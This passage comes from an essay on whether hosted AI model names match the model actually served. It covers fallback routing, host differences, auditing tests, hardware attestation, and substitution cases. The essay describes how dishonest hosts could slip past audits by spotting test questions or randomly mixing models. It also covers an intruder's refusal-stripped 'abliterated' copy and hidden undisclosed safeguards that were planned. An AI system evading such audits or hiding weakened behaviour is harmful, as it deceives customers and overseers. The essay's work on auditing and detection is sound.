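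Google kept redirecting model names after the complaints. It shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, eleven days after announcing the shutdown, and pointed the name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Since October it has also sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, which has no "preview" in its name, to that model's successor. Customers now get more warning than in May 2025, though, and since January 2026 Google has published the expected retirement dates of some models.

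### Undated names that are meant to stay fixed

Anthropic's recent model names look like aliases, but they come with a firmer promise than Google's dated preview did. Through Claude 4.5, Anthropic put a date in the full identifier, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. In October 2025 it still told customers that the date ensured consistency and that models with the same date were identical on every platform. It dropped the date with Claude 4.6. An identifier such as `claude-opus-4-6` is the full name of one snapshot. Anthropic promises not to change the weights "or configuration" behind it, and gives an improved version a new identifier.

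The new style is easy to misread. Abraham and Bucknall studied these names closely, yet they list `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an alias in one passage and explain in another that such identifiers are fixed.

One snapshot may also have several names. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service request Claude Opus 4.6 as `anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1`. Amazon also sells access through Claude Platform on AWS, where the name is `claude-opus-4-6`, according to AWS's *Available models*. These variations do little harm, since Anthropic publishes which names are equivalent.

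In this promise, "configuration" does not cover the safety classifiers or other systems around the model. Anthropic tells customers who notice an unexpected change in a stable model that the most likely cause is an update to those systems.

### When another model answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A customer who requests Fable 5 may get an answer from a less capable model, even though Anthropic has not reassigned the name to a different model.

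Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains when a different model answers a request sent to Fable 5. The same process applies to Fable 5.1. Classifiers check every request for certain dangerous or sensitive subjects, including methods of cyberattack and much of biology. When they flag a request in one of the Claude apps, Anthropic reruns it on an Opus model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Opus then answers the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

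At first the substitute was Opus 4.8. Anthropic now uses Opus 5 for flagged questions about biology and chemistry and keeps Opus 4.8 for those about cyberattacks. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so something the user never typed can cause a switch. Users can turn switching off, so that a flagged conversation pauses instead. Switching is off by default for programmers, whose software receives a refusal unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

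Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's report at launch that more than 95% of sessions with Fable involved no switch. Anthropic has since extended the arrangement to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, with the same notice and label.

Anthropic tells the user when a different model has answered, so "Claude Fable 5" still refers to one model, and the label keeps the name accurate, unlike the redirected Gemini name. Problems arise when somebody combines many answers into a single score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis counted the substitute model's answers, so its scores for Fable 5 partly measured another model. Vals AI, another tester, published two sets of results, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted each refusal as a failure.

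In Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. A separate log entry recorded the switch, but the response did not, so a tester who saved only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Agents' Last Exam therefore also compares models on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Both ways of counting are valid, but they measure different things, and the name "Fable 5" doesn't show whether a score includes the substitute's work.

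Anthropic originally planned to give users no notice for one kind of request, those seeking help to develop the most advanced language models. Fable 5 would answer these itself instead of passing them to another model, with safeguards that limited how useful the answers were. According to the system card, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

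Within days Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In the statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had chosen hidden safeguards because they could be aimed more narrowly and were ready sooner. It said visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them.

The hidden version would have involved no second model, so the label "Fable 5" would have been correct on every answer. It would still have been worse for anyone relying on the name, because users could not have told which answers Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The affected requests would have been a small share of traffic, but concentrated among people who build language models. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on that kind of work might have concluded that the model was bad at it.

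### One name at several hosts

The same name can also refer to different services when several companies run the same model. Abraham and Bucknall found differences in filters, precision and retirement dates. For example, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so GPT-5's refusals may differ between the two.

Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the precision it uses for individual models, so people outside the company often don't know what precision a host uses. Together AI says it runs OpenAI's open model `gpt-oss-120b` in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same model without stating the precision. It may well use the same format, but a researcher who gets different scores from the two hosts can't tell whether a difference in precision is the reason.

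A developer and a cloud host may retire the same model months apart. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Cohere withdrew an early version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Bedrock went on serving it until the following August. A researcher who missed the first deadline had several more months to repeat an old experiment on Bedrock, if she accepted any differences in Amazon's filters.

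A company may also update the safeguards on its own service before those on its partners' services. When Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, it released the new version first on its own apps and platform, with the services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft "to follow". Until those services were updated, Fable 5 could have answered a toxicology question on one platform and refused the same question on another, although the weights were the same.

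Open models have the most hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied calls made in the last three months of 2025 through AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares hosts and directs requests to them. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, of which 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Hosts often charged close to the developer's price for a model, but they varied much more in speed, reliability, error messages and the length of text they accepted. A host that accepts only short texts may fail on a long contract that another host can handle with the same weights.

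Li and colleagues conclude that customers really buy a "service object", which they define as

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the model variant, p is the host, π is the way software communicates with the model, W is the length of text it can handle, C is the price, L is the speed, R is the reliability and t is the time of measurement. Two services are the same only if all eight match. This is a useful checklist for a buyer but an impractical basis for a name, since every price cut would create a new object. A researcher mostly needs v, p and t, along with the precision and filters, which the definition does not list separately.

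In one comparison, choosing among hosts cut the cost of running the model Qwen3-32B by 37.8%. In another, it raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% over DeepSeek's own service. The team works for AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that switching between hosts is worthwhile. They did not test whether the cheaper and faster hosts gave equally good answers, and they acknowledge that they cannot confirm every host ran the same weights.

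Hosts may also replace a model on their own initiative. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, a customer of the hosting company Vercel asked why it was still charging for Gemini 3 Pro after Google had withdrawn it. His tests had made him suspect he was getting a different model. A Vercel employee confirmed that the company had rerouted the requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep customers' apps working, and promised clearer warnings in future. Google had published a notice when it made the same substitution, but this customer found out by testing the model and complaining.

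Tencent Cloud kept an old model under a name that the developer had moved to a new one. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek switched `deepseek-v4-flash` from a preview version to the finished one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, which had the same architecture but new training in the final stages. Tencent Cloud also offered the finished version, but it told customers using the existing name that it was postponing their switch to test the new model further and avoid disrupting their work. During the postponement, `deepseek-v4-flash` meant the finished model at DeepSeek and the preview at Tencent. Anyone who published test results under that name in August would have had to state the host as well as the date.

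## Can an outsider tell whether the model served is the one named?

In the cases so far, people learned of a substitution from a provider's notice, a field in the response, or their own suspicions about the answers. A provider that wanted to hide a substitution would publish no notice and put the expected name in the field, so an outsider would have only the answers as evidence.

One question is not enough to identify a model, because models usually pick each token partly at random and so answer the same question in different ways. Turning off the randomness doesn't solve the problem. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, turned it off for two open models and sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies. They never got an exact match, probably because of small differences in hardware and software. Asking the model its name is unreliable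 too, because a provider can instruct it to give a false one. Testers therefore collect many answers and compare how often each one occurs.

### Comparing an endpoint with published weights

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. An auditor sends the same prompts to an endpoint and to a copy of the published weights that she runs herself. She then computes the distance between the two sets of answers:

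D = S(reference, reference) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × S(reference, endpoint)

Here S is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two reference answers agree on average at 20 positions out of 50, two endpoint answers at 24, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 15. Then D = 20 + 24 − 30 = 14. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

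To find out whether chance could produce a distance of 14, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and compute D again. She repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If hardly any splits give a distance of 14 or more, she concludes that the endpoint answers differently from the reference.

In trials with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of attempts. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and eleven differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test could not show what any company had changed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team published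 its code and data so that others can repeat the work.

Gao and colleagues also had to decide which weights counted as Meta's. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit precision and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both. A host that openly ran an 8-bit version could therefore fail, even if Meta would let that version share the name.

### Watching an endpoint for changes

Outsiders have no weights to compare with a closed model such as Claude. They can still compare an endpoint with its own past.

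Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, did this by sending the single letter "x" and requesting one token in reply. Before a model picks a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers contain far more information than the chosen token does. They fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over many requests and compute

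S = (1/n) × Σ |average log probability of token i before − average after|

where n is the number of different tokens that appear in the lists. Shuffling the requests then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

The comparison used 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, made by training them slightly further, deleting some weights or adding noise. Each method was scored on a scale from 0.5, for guessing, to 1, for separating altered from unaltered models perfectly. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1. A set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332, while the equality test scored 0.670 and would cost $146.

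The researchers queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved open models, so publishing a model's weights evidently does not keep the services that run it stable. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. No provider confirmed any of the 37, and they may not all involve new weights. At the host Chutes, the tokens in one model's replies changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

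Log probabilities are also easy to withhold. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, returned them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. Even with the randomness turned off, when most prompts always produce the same first token, a border input sometimes produces one of the two and sometimes the other, because tiny variations in the calculation decide the tie. Even slight further training usually breaks the near-tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing.

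The researchers find border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. To check for a change, they send five border inputs three times each and compare the answers with earlier ones. The method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, while the best competing text-only method scored 0.88 and cost $67. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log explains one of them. On 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

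Neither method would have exposed the mistake in the X-1 example. The lab served the wrong weights from the first day, so the endpoint would have looked stable for a year. The methods would have flagged a change only when the lab switched to the right weights.

### Identifying a model from one-word answers

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tries to identify which of many known models an endpoint is running. He sent 94 models 96 requests, such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only," repeating each request at least eight times per model, and counted the answers. Models mostly give the same few words, but each also has some unusual answers that it tends to repeat. A model that answers "petrichor" where most answer "lavender" will probably do so again.

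To identify an endpoint, he asks it the same questions and gives every known model m a score:

score(m) = Σ log [ (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V) ]

The sum runs over the endpoint's answers. For each answer, n is the number of times model m gave it when Parikh built the model's profile, N is the number of answers to that question in the profile, and V is the number of different answers the models gave to that question, plus one. The model with the highest score is the best match. Without the added 0.1, a single answer missing from a model's profile would rule that model out.

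Take two invented models, Alder and Birch, with eight answers to each question in their profiles, and suppose that V is 20 for every question. The bottom of the fraction is then always 8 + 2 = 10. An endpoint gives three answers:

| Question and answer | Times Alder gave it | Alder's fraction | Times Birch gave it | Birch's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird: "owl" | 6 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Smell: "petrichor" | 8 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.01 |
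| Poet: "Rumi" | 2 | 0.21 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Sum of the logarithms | | −2.27 | | −7.15 |

Together, the three answers favor Alder, even though the third favors Birch. The gap of 4.89 means that Alder was about 133 times as likely as Birch to give these three answers.

With 40 real answers, Parikh's method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, compared with about 1% for guessing. It also identified all ten models that Parikh tested under code names at another host. However, it can only choose among models it has profiles for, so it will give an unfamiliar model the name of its nearest relative. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) also distinguishes models by very short answers. Bruckner sampled 165 models for less than $35 and could verify a model's identity with an error rate of 7.3%.

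### The four endpoints that did not match

On 2 October 2026 Parikh audited 96 OpenRouter endpoints advertised as serving 13 open models, and 92 matched the advertised model. His test was easier than the one used in 2024, when only 20 out of 31 passed. An endpoint passes if the advertised model is the closest match among the 94 models, so a compressed copy will usually pass. When he compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, 22 of the 96 stood out, including the four that had failed to match.

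| Claimed model | Closest match | Rank of the claimed model among 94 | Parikh's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | A different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Probably the right model with reasoning off |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |

There is strong evidence that the Llama endpoint, listed as Meta's Maverick, was serving Google's Gemma. When Parikh asked the endpoint which model it was, it answered Gemma 4 in two of three replies. Hosts charge by the token, and each model's tokenizer splits text differently. For three test messages, the host billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same as Gemma hosts, whereas other Maverick hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. Customers who did not choose a host were affected too, since four of the ten calls Parikh made to Maverick that way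 returned Gemma's token counts. The host told him that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release and did not address the counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint.

The Kimi endpoint answered without reasoning first, while other hosts' copies of K2.5 reasoned every time. When Parikh turned reasoning off at those hosts, the three he could score were also identified as K2, the earlier model. The Kimi endpoint may therefore have been serving K2.5 with reasoning off, although K2 served under the newer name would have looked the same. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) had a similar problem. Its test flagged a different model 78% of the time and the same model at a different reasoning effort 61% of the time, but it flagged a small change of temperature, the setting that controls randomness,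 only 8% of the time.

Parikh could not identify the model behind the DeepSeek endpoint. Its closest match changed from Qwen 3.8 27B to Grok 4.5 in later runs, so it is probably neither. It also reasoned at far greater length than another host's copy of the DeepSeek model, and Parikh thinks the evidence suggests the endpoint was not running DeepSeek's weights.

Mistral's own service was the endpoint that failed for Mistral Small 3.2. Its answers were closest to those of a later release, Mistral Small 2603, in two runs and to those of an older model, Mixtral 8x22B, in the third. Mistral may have pointed the old name to the newer release. But it billed 12 more input tokens per message than the other hosts, so it may instead be serving the right weights with a short piece of added text. The two releases share a tokenizer, so the billing doesn't show which explanation is correct.

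### Which endpoint sets the standard?

Parikh had built his profiles by requesting each model by name from OpenRouter, which chose the host. The profile for Mistral Small 3.2 could therefore include answers from Mistral's own endpoint, which later failed to match that profile. He estimated that endpoint's share by finding the mixture of its answers and the other hosts' answers that best reproduced the profile. The failed endpoint's estimated share was 17% for Mistral Small 3.2, 10% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2% for Kimi K2.5 and 0.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. Like Linnaeus's syntypes for the Asian elephant, the reference material for Mistral Small 3.2 may have come from two different things.

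Such contamination should make a bad endpoint look better, because the auditor is partly comparing the endpoint with itself. It therefore probably doesn't explain the four failures, though it might have hidden others. To check, Parikh rescored the endpoints, replacing the claimed model's profile with answers collected on the day of the audit from matching hosts other than the one under test. All four still failed. Mistral Small 3.2 dropped from fifth place to tenth at Mistral's endpoint, and DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped from fourth to seventh at DeepSeek's, as one would expect if contamination had improved their earlier ranks. Of the 91 matching endpoints he could check this way, 90 still matched, and the other fell narrowly to second place.

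The new profiles were cleaner but not fully independent of the old ones, which Parikh had used to choose the hosts. They also treat the answers of the majority of hosts as the standard for Mistral Small 3.2, and by that standard the company that made the model is wrong.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption and treat the developer's official endpoint as a trusted reference. Their test asks a reseller's model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and checks whether its choices follow the same pattern as the official endpoint's. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. An auditor who used this method on Mistral Small 3.2 would probably conclude that the other hosts were serving the wrong model, because Parikh found that their answers differed clearly from those of Mistral's endpoint.

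She could get further by downloading the published weights, running them herself and asking the 96 questions, as Gao and colleagues did with their prompts for Llama. Parikh relied on hosted copies. If the downloaded weights answered like the other hosts, Mistral's endpoint would be the one that differs from the published weights. But Mistral could reply that its customers are buying "Mistral Small 3.2" as Mistral serves it, including any text it adds. No number of answers can refute that reply, because it concerns what the name refers to, which Mistral would have to have stated beforehand.

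For closed models, the developer's endpoint is the only reference available. An outsider can use it to check a reseller but has nothing to check the developer against.

### Honest endpoints that fail and dishonest ones that pass

Hosts often add their own text to a customer's message. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this on five small open models by changing only the system prompt. They tried a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. Although the weights had not changed, the equality test rejected the model in 10 of the 15 cases (67%), including three of the five that used a single space. The rank-based uniformity test, which uses the reference model's probabilities, rejected it in 8 (53%).

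Wang and colleagues count these as false accusations, which is right if the name refers to the weights. If it refers to the whole served system, the test correctly detected a change. Gao and colleagues designed the test to compare answers, whatever the cause of a difference. An auditor who wants to accuse a host of swapping models needs a test that is less sensitive to added text.

Wang and colleagues' own method gives the model a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and records which one it picks. Added text seldom changes this preference. The method wrongly rejected only 1 of the 15 cases and distinguished every pair among 36 models. It accepted seven of nine live OpenRouter endpoints, while the equality test accepted one. Nobody outside the hosts knows what they were running, so it is unclear which verdicts were right.

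Services often add text to a user's prompt. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints did not follow the model's official chat template. Parikh noticed that a one-line question used 1,247 input tokens with xAI's Grok 4.7 and 12 with GPT-4o. Either xAI or OpenRouter was evidently adding a long text before his question, but he could not see the text or tell which company had added it. A system prompt lowered the accuracy of his own method by 6 to 16 percentage points.

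A dishonest host can also recognise well-known test questions, send those to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else, or it can mix the two models at random. Wang and colleagues' method could no longer detect GPT-4o-mini substituted for GPT-4o once half the requests went to the real model. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit version of a model with answers from the original, the equality test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version. Auditors can keep some questions secret to defeat a host that recognises the published ones, but random mixing would still weaken the evidence.

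### Contracts that restrict testing

An outsider may also need permission to run these tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they surveyed restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere does so explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid customers from using their services to build competing products, in language that could plausibly cover benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

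The figure of six may overstate the obstacle, because five of the six depend on a broad reading of the clause. Abraham and Bucknall's example of enforcement is Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access, which press reports linked partly to benchmarking. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university researcher. Still, a researcher who depends on an account for other work may not want to risk losing it.

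Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. The timing of that notice would matter, because a provider that knew of an audit in advance could make sure it passed.

### What hardware attestation would prove

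Hardware attestation lets a provider prove what it is running without showing anyone the weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter through software. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, sets out the general procedure, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies a version of it to language models. Roughly, it works like this:

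1. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the program that it loads into the protected area.
2. That program computes a hash of the model's weights.
3. For each answer, the protected system signs a statement that links the answer to the weights, the customer's question and the system prompt.
4. The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to a genuine chip and compares the hashes with the ones she expects.

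If the lab in the X-1 example had published the hash of weights A and offered attestation, the first customer to check on 1 March would have received the hash of B. She would not have needed reference answers or statistics. Added text would not have misled her either, because the attestation covers the system prompt separately from the weights.

Imamura warns that customers who cannot inspect a secret program learn only that "something with this digest is running", where a digest is a hash. They do not learn whether the program is safe or any good. But the digest is nearly enough to verify a name, because customers can check whether they are getting X-1 by matching the hash of the weights to the published one, and leave quality to other tests. As with a signed manifest, they still depend on the lab to have listed the right hash.

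Imamura's proposal could also connect a model to its safety report. An auditor's program would examine the secret files inside a protected area and sign a statement linking its findings to the files' hash. Anyone who later received the same hash from the service would know that the findings concerned the same files. The developer could still run many audits and publish only the favorable results. Imamura has demonstrated the idea on a short program, and applying it to the safety tests of a large model would take much more work.

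Attestation requires trust in the chip maker and in whoever has physical access to the machine. *πCreds* (2026) reports research showing that an attacker can extract the signing key by intercepting traffic between a processor and its memory, which makes the guarantee worthless. Chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks, so *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that customers must trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. That trust is reasonable when a developer rents machines from a separate company, but less so when the company under suspicion owns the data centre. Even then, tampering with chips takes far more effort and intent than loading the wrong file.

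The protection slows a model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without it, and found that it reduced output by less than 3% when the model served 64 requests at once, though a single request ran about 15% slower. Large models need several graphics processors, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's current chips extend the protection to the links between processors.

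Customers of the largest providers cannot yet use any of this to check that a model is the one named. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a service, and that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not offer it to customers who call models through them, although both companies sell the underlying technology. It estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

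## What happened when an AI model was found under the wrong label?

Parikh could not resolve two of his four failed endpoints because only the hosts knew what they were running. In three other cases, people who knew the facts disclosed them, so we can trace what happened to the model, its name and the results already published under that name.

### An intruder's copy at Prime Intellect

Prime Intellect, which runs open models for paying customers, offered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under the name `deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash`. At 01:24 UTC on 8 November 2026, an intruder replaced a deployment behind that name with an "abliterated" copy, one modified to refuse fewer requests or none. The copy answered customers for just over 53 hours, until 06:35 on 10 November, according to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026).

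The intruder used weights that were already public and did not change the chat template, the tokenizer or the serving configuration. Prime Intellect later tested the copy on three collections of harmful requests and counted the refusals.

| Test | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the copy |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (100 requests) | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT (313 requests) | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench (240 requests) | 198 | 0 |

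The company found no effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or on τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools and follow rules. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, calls the swap invisible to every capability test, but the company reported only two. Still, a customer who checked the endpoint with science questions would probably have found nothing wrong. The copy would probably also have matched a stored record of the original's behaviour, unless that record included harmful requests.

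Testing the model with five randomly chosen HarmBench requests would have been enough to detect the swap. The original refused 82.5% of the HarmBench requests, so it would answer all five only about once in 6,000 attempts, whereas the copy would do so almost every time. A customer who ran this check every hour would get one or two false alarms a year. Parikh's one-word questions might well have missed the swap, since a modified copy would probably still resemble DeepSeek V4.1 Flash more than it resembled any other model.

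Prime Intellect has not explained how it discovered the intrusion. The public learned of it through OpenRouter, which had sent some of its customers' requests to the endpoint and emailed those affected. A developer known as Theo posted the email, in which, Faisal reports, OpenRouter blamed "an attacker with administrative access". Such an attacker might also have been able to switch off an automatic check of the files' hashes, so hashing protects a provider better against its own mistakes than against intruders.

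The company corrected the artifact and kept the name. Traffic began returning to the original model at 05:38 on 10 November, and for about an hour customers could have reached either model. The company later took the cluster out of service, and the endpoint has served no requests since the early hours of 13 November. It is unclear whether customers got back DeepSeek's September or October weights, because Prime Intellect's name for the endpoint has no date and its notice does not specify the release.

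Prime Intellect contacted the affected customers and advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review the answers they had received. The company could not review the answers itself because it does not log requests. That policy protected the customers' privacy, and the company found no evidence that the intruder had recorded their questions or the model's answers. But without logs, the company probably cannot work out how many harmful requests the copy answered.

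Neither Prime Intellect nor Faisal identifies any published test results from those 53 hours. A researcher who had published such results would have to withdraw a refusal score, but could reasonably keep a science score with a note about the swap. She might never hear of the problem, though, because the page with the company's notice is marked for exclusion from search results, deliberately or by mistake.

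### The Maverick that Meta tested and the one it released

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. When promoting Maverick, it mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena and now simply as Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. On this kind of scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

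The score of 1417 was the second highest on the site, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison reported that Maverick was in second place, then corrected himself. He had missed the reference to an experimental version, which was not the model Meta had released. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, credits "attentive testers" with discovering the difference.

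The tested model's full name was `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could judge for themselves. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

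Strictly speaking, Meta's label was not false, since both the long name and the announcement included the word "experimental". But many readers would take an experimental version of Maverick to be an early draft of the released model, not a variant tuned to win votes. Later evidence suggests this was more than careless wording. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

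LMArena then tested the released weights from Hugging Face as a separate model. The Decoder reported that they ranked 32nd by 12 April. Anyone who had chosen the released Maverick because of its high ranking had relied on votes for a different model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested as many as 27 private models on the site in a single month before the release. They objected that some developers could test many variants and publish only the best score, a score that is likely to be partly luck. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

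LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new visitors vote. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena was defending its own site and most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it. They disagree about how much luck inflates a score, but even an accurate score of 1417 would have misled people about the released Maverick.

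Singh and colleagues also warned that a model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to match the publicly available one. LMArena replied that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's place on the leaderboard, which LMArena had earlier blamed on Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy.

Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), require a developer that wants a score published before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If Arena determines that the two differ, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. When a developer has tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

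The policy does not explain how Arena would detect a difference. For an open model, Arena could ask for the hashes of the tested files and compare them with the published ones. Matching hashes would not rule out every difference, because the April policy also lets a developer choose a system prompt for the test. An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence about system prompts.

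*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, still repeats the original score of 1417, labelled "experimental chat". It treats the score as a marketing claim and advises readers to keep it separate from the results on Meta's model card.

### What researchers believed about text-davinci-002

In an older case, from 2022, researchers had the right weights and the right name for a model but were mistaken about how OpenAI had trained it. The model has long been out of service, so the case is now mainly of historical interest.

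OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first wrote examples of good answers and ranked answers from the company's models. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

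OpenAI announced that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on its service for programmers, where one of them was later called `text-davinci-002`. In a footnote that many readers evidently missed, OpenAI added that the models on the service were updated versions, trained by a "similar but slightly different" method that it would describe in a later publication.

In November 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published a post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", now known as *Mysteries of mode collapse*. "Mode collapse" here means that a model strongly favours a few answers when many would be reasonable. The post's author, who writes as Janus, compared `text-davinci-002` with `davinci`, an older model without its extra training. Asked whether bugs are real, `text-davinci-002` gave almost the same answer every time, often assigning a probability above 99% to the next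 token. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while `davinci`'s answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

Janus also tried to make the model depart from its usual answers. After Janus rewrote part of an answer about bugs, the model often still ended with the same sentence, word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and raising it to 1.9 soon produced nonsense. Janus attributed this behaviour to RLHF.

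Several sources Janus considered credible then revealed that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. Janus had discussed the supposed effects of RLHF on this model with dozens of people over several months. Nobody had objected, which Janus thought might have been taken as confirmation. A hash could not have exposed the mistake, because the weights were the right ones. Behavioural tests would have been poor evidence of how OpenAI had trained the model, so the correction had to come from people who knew its training history.

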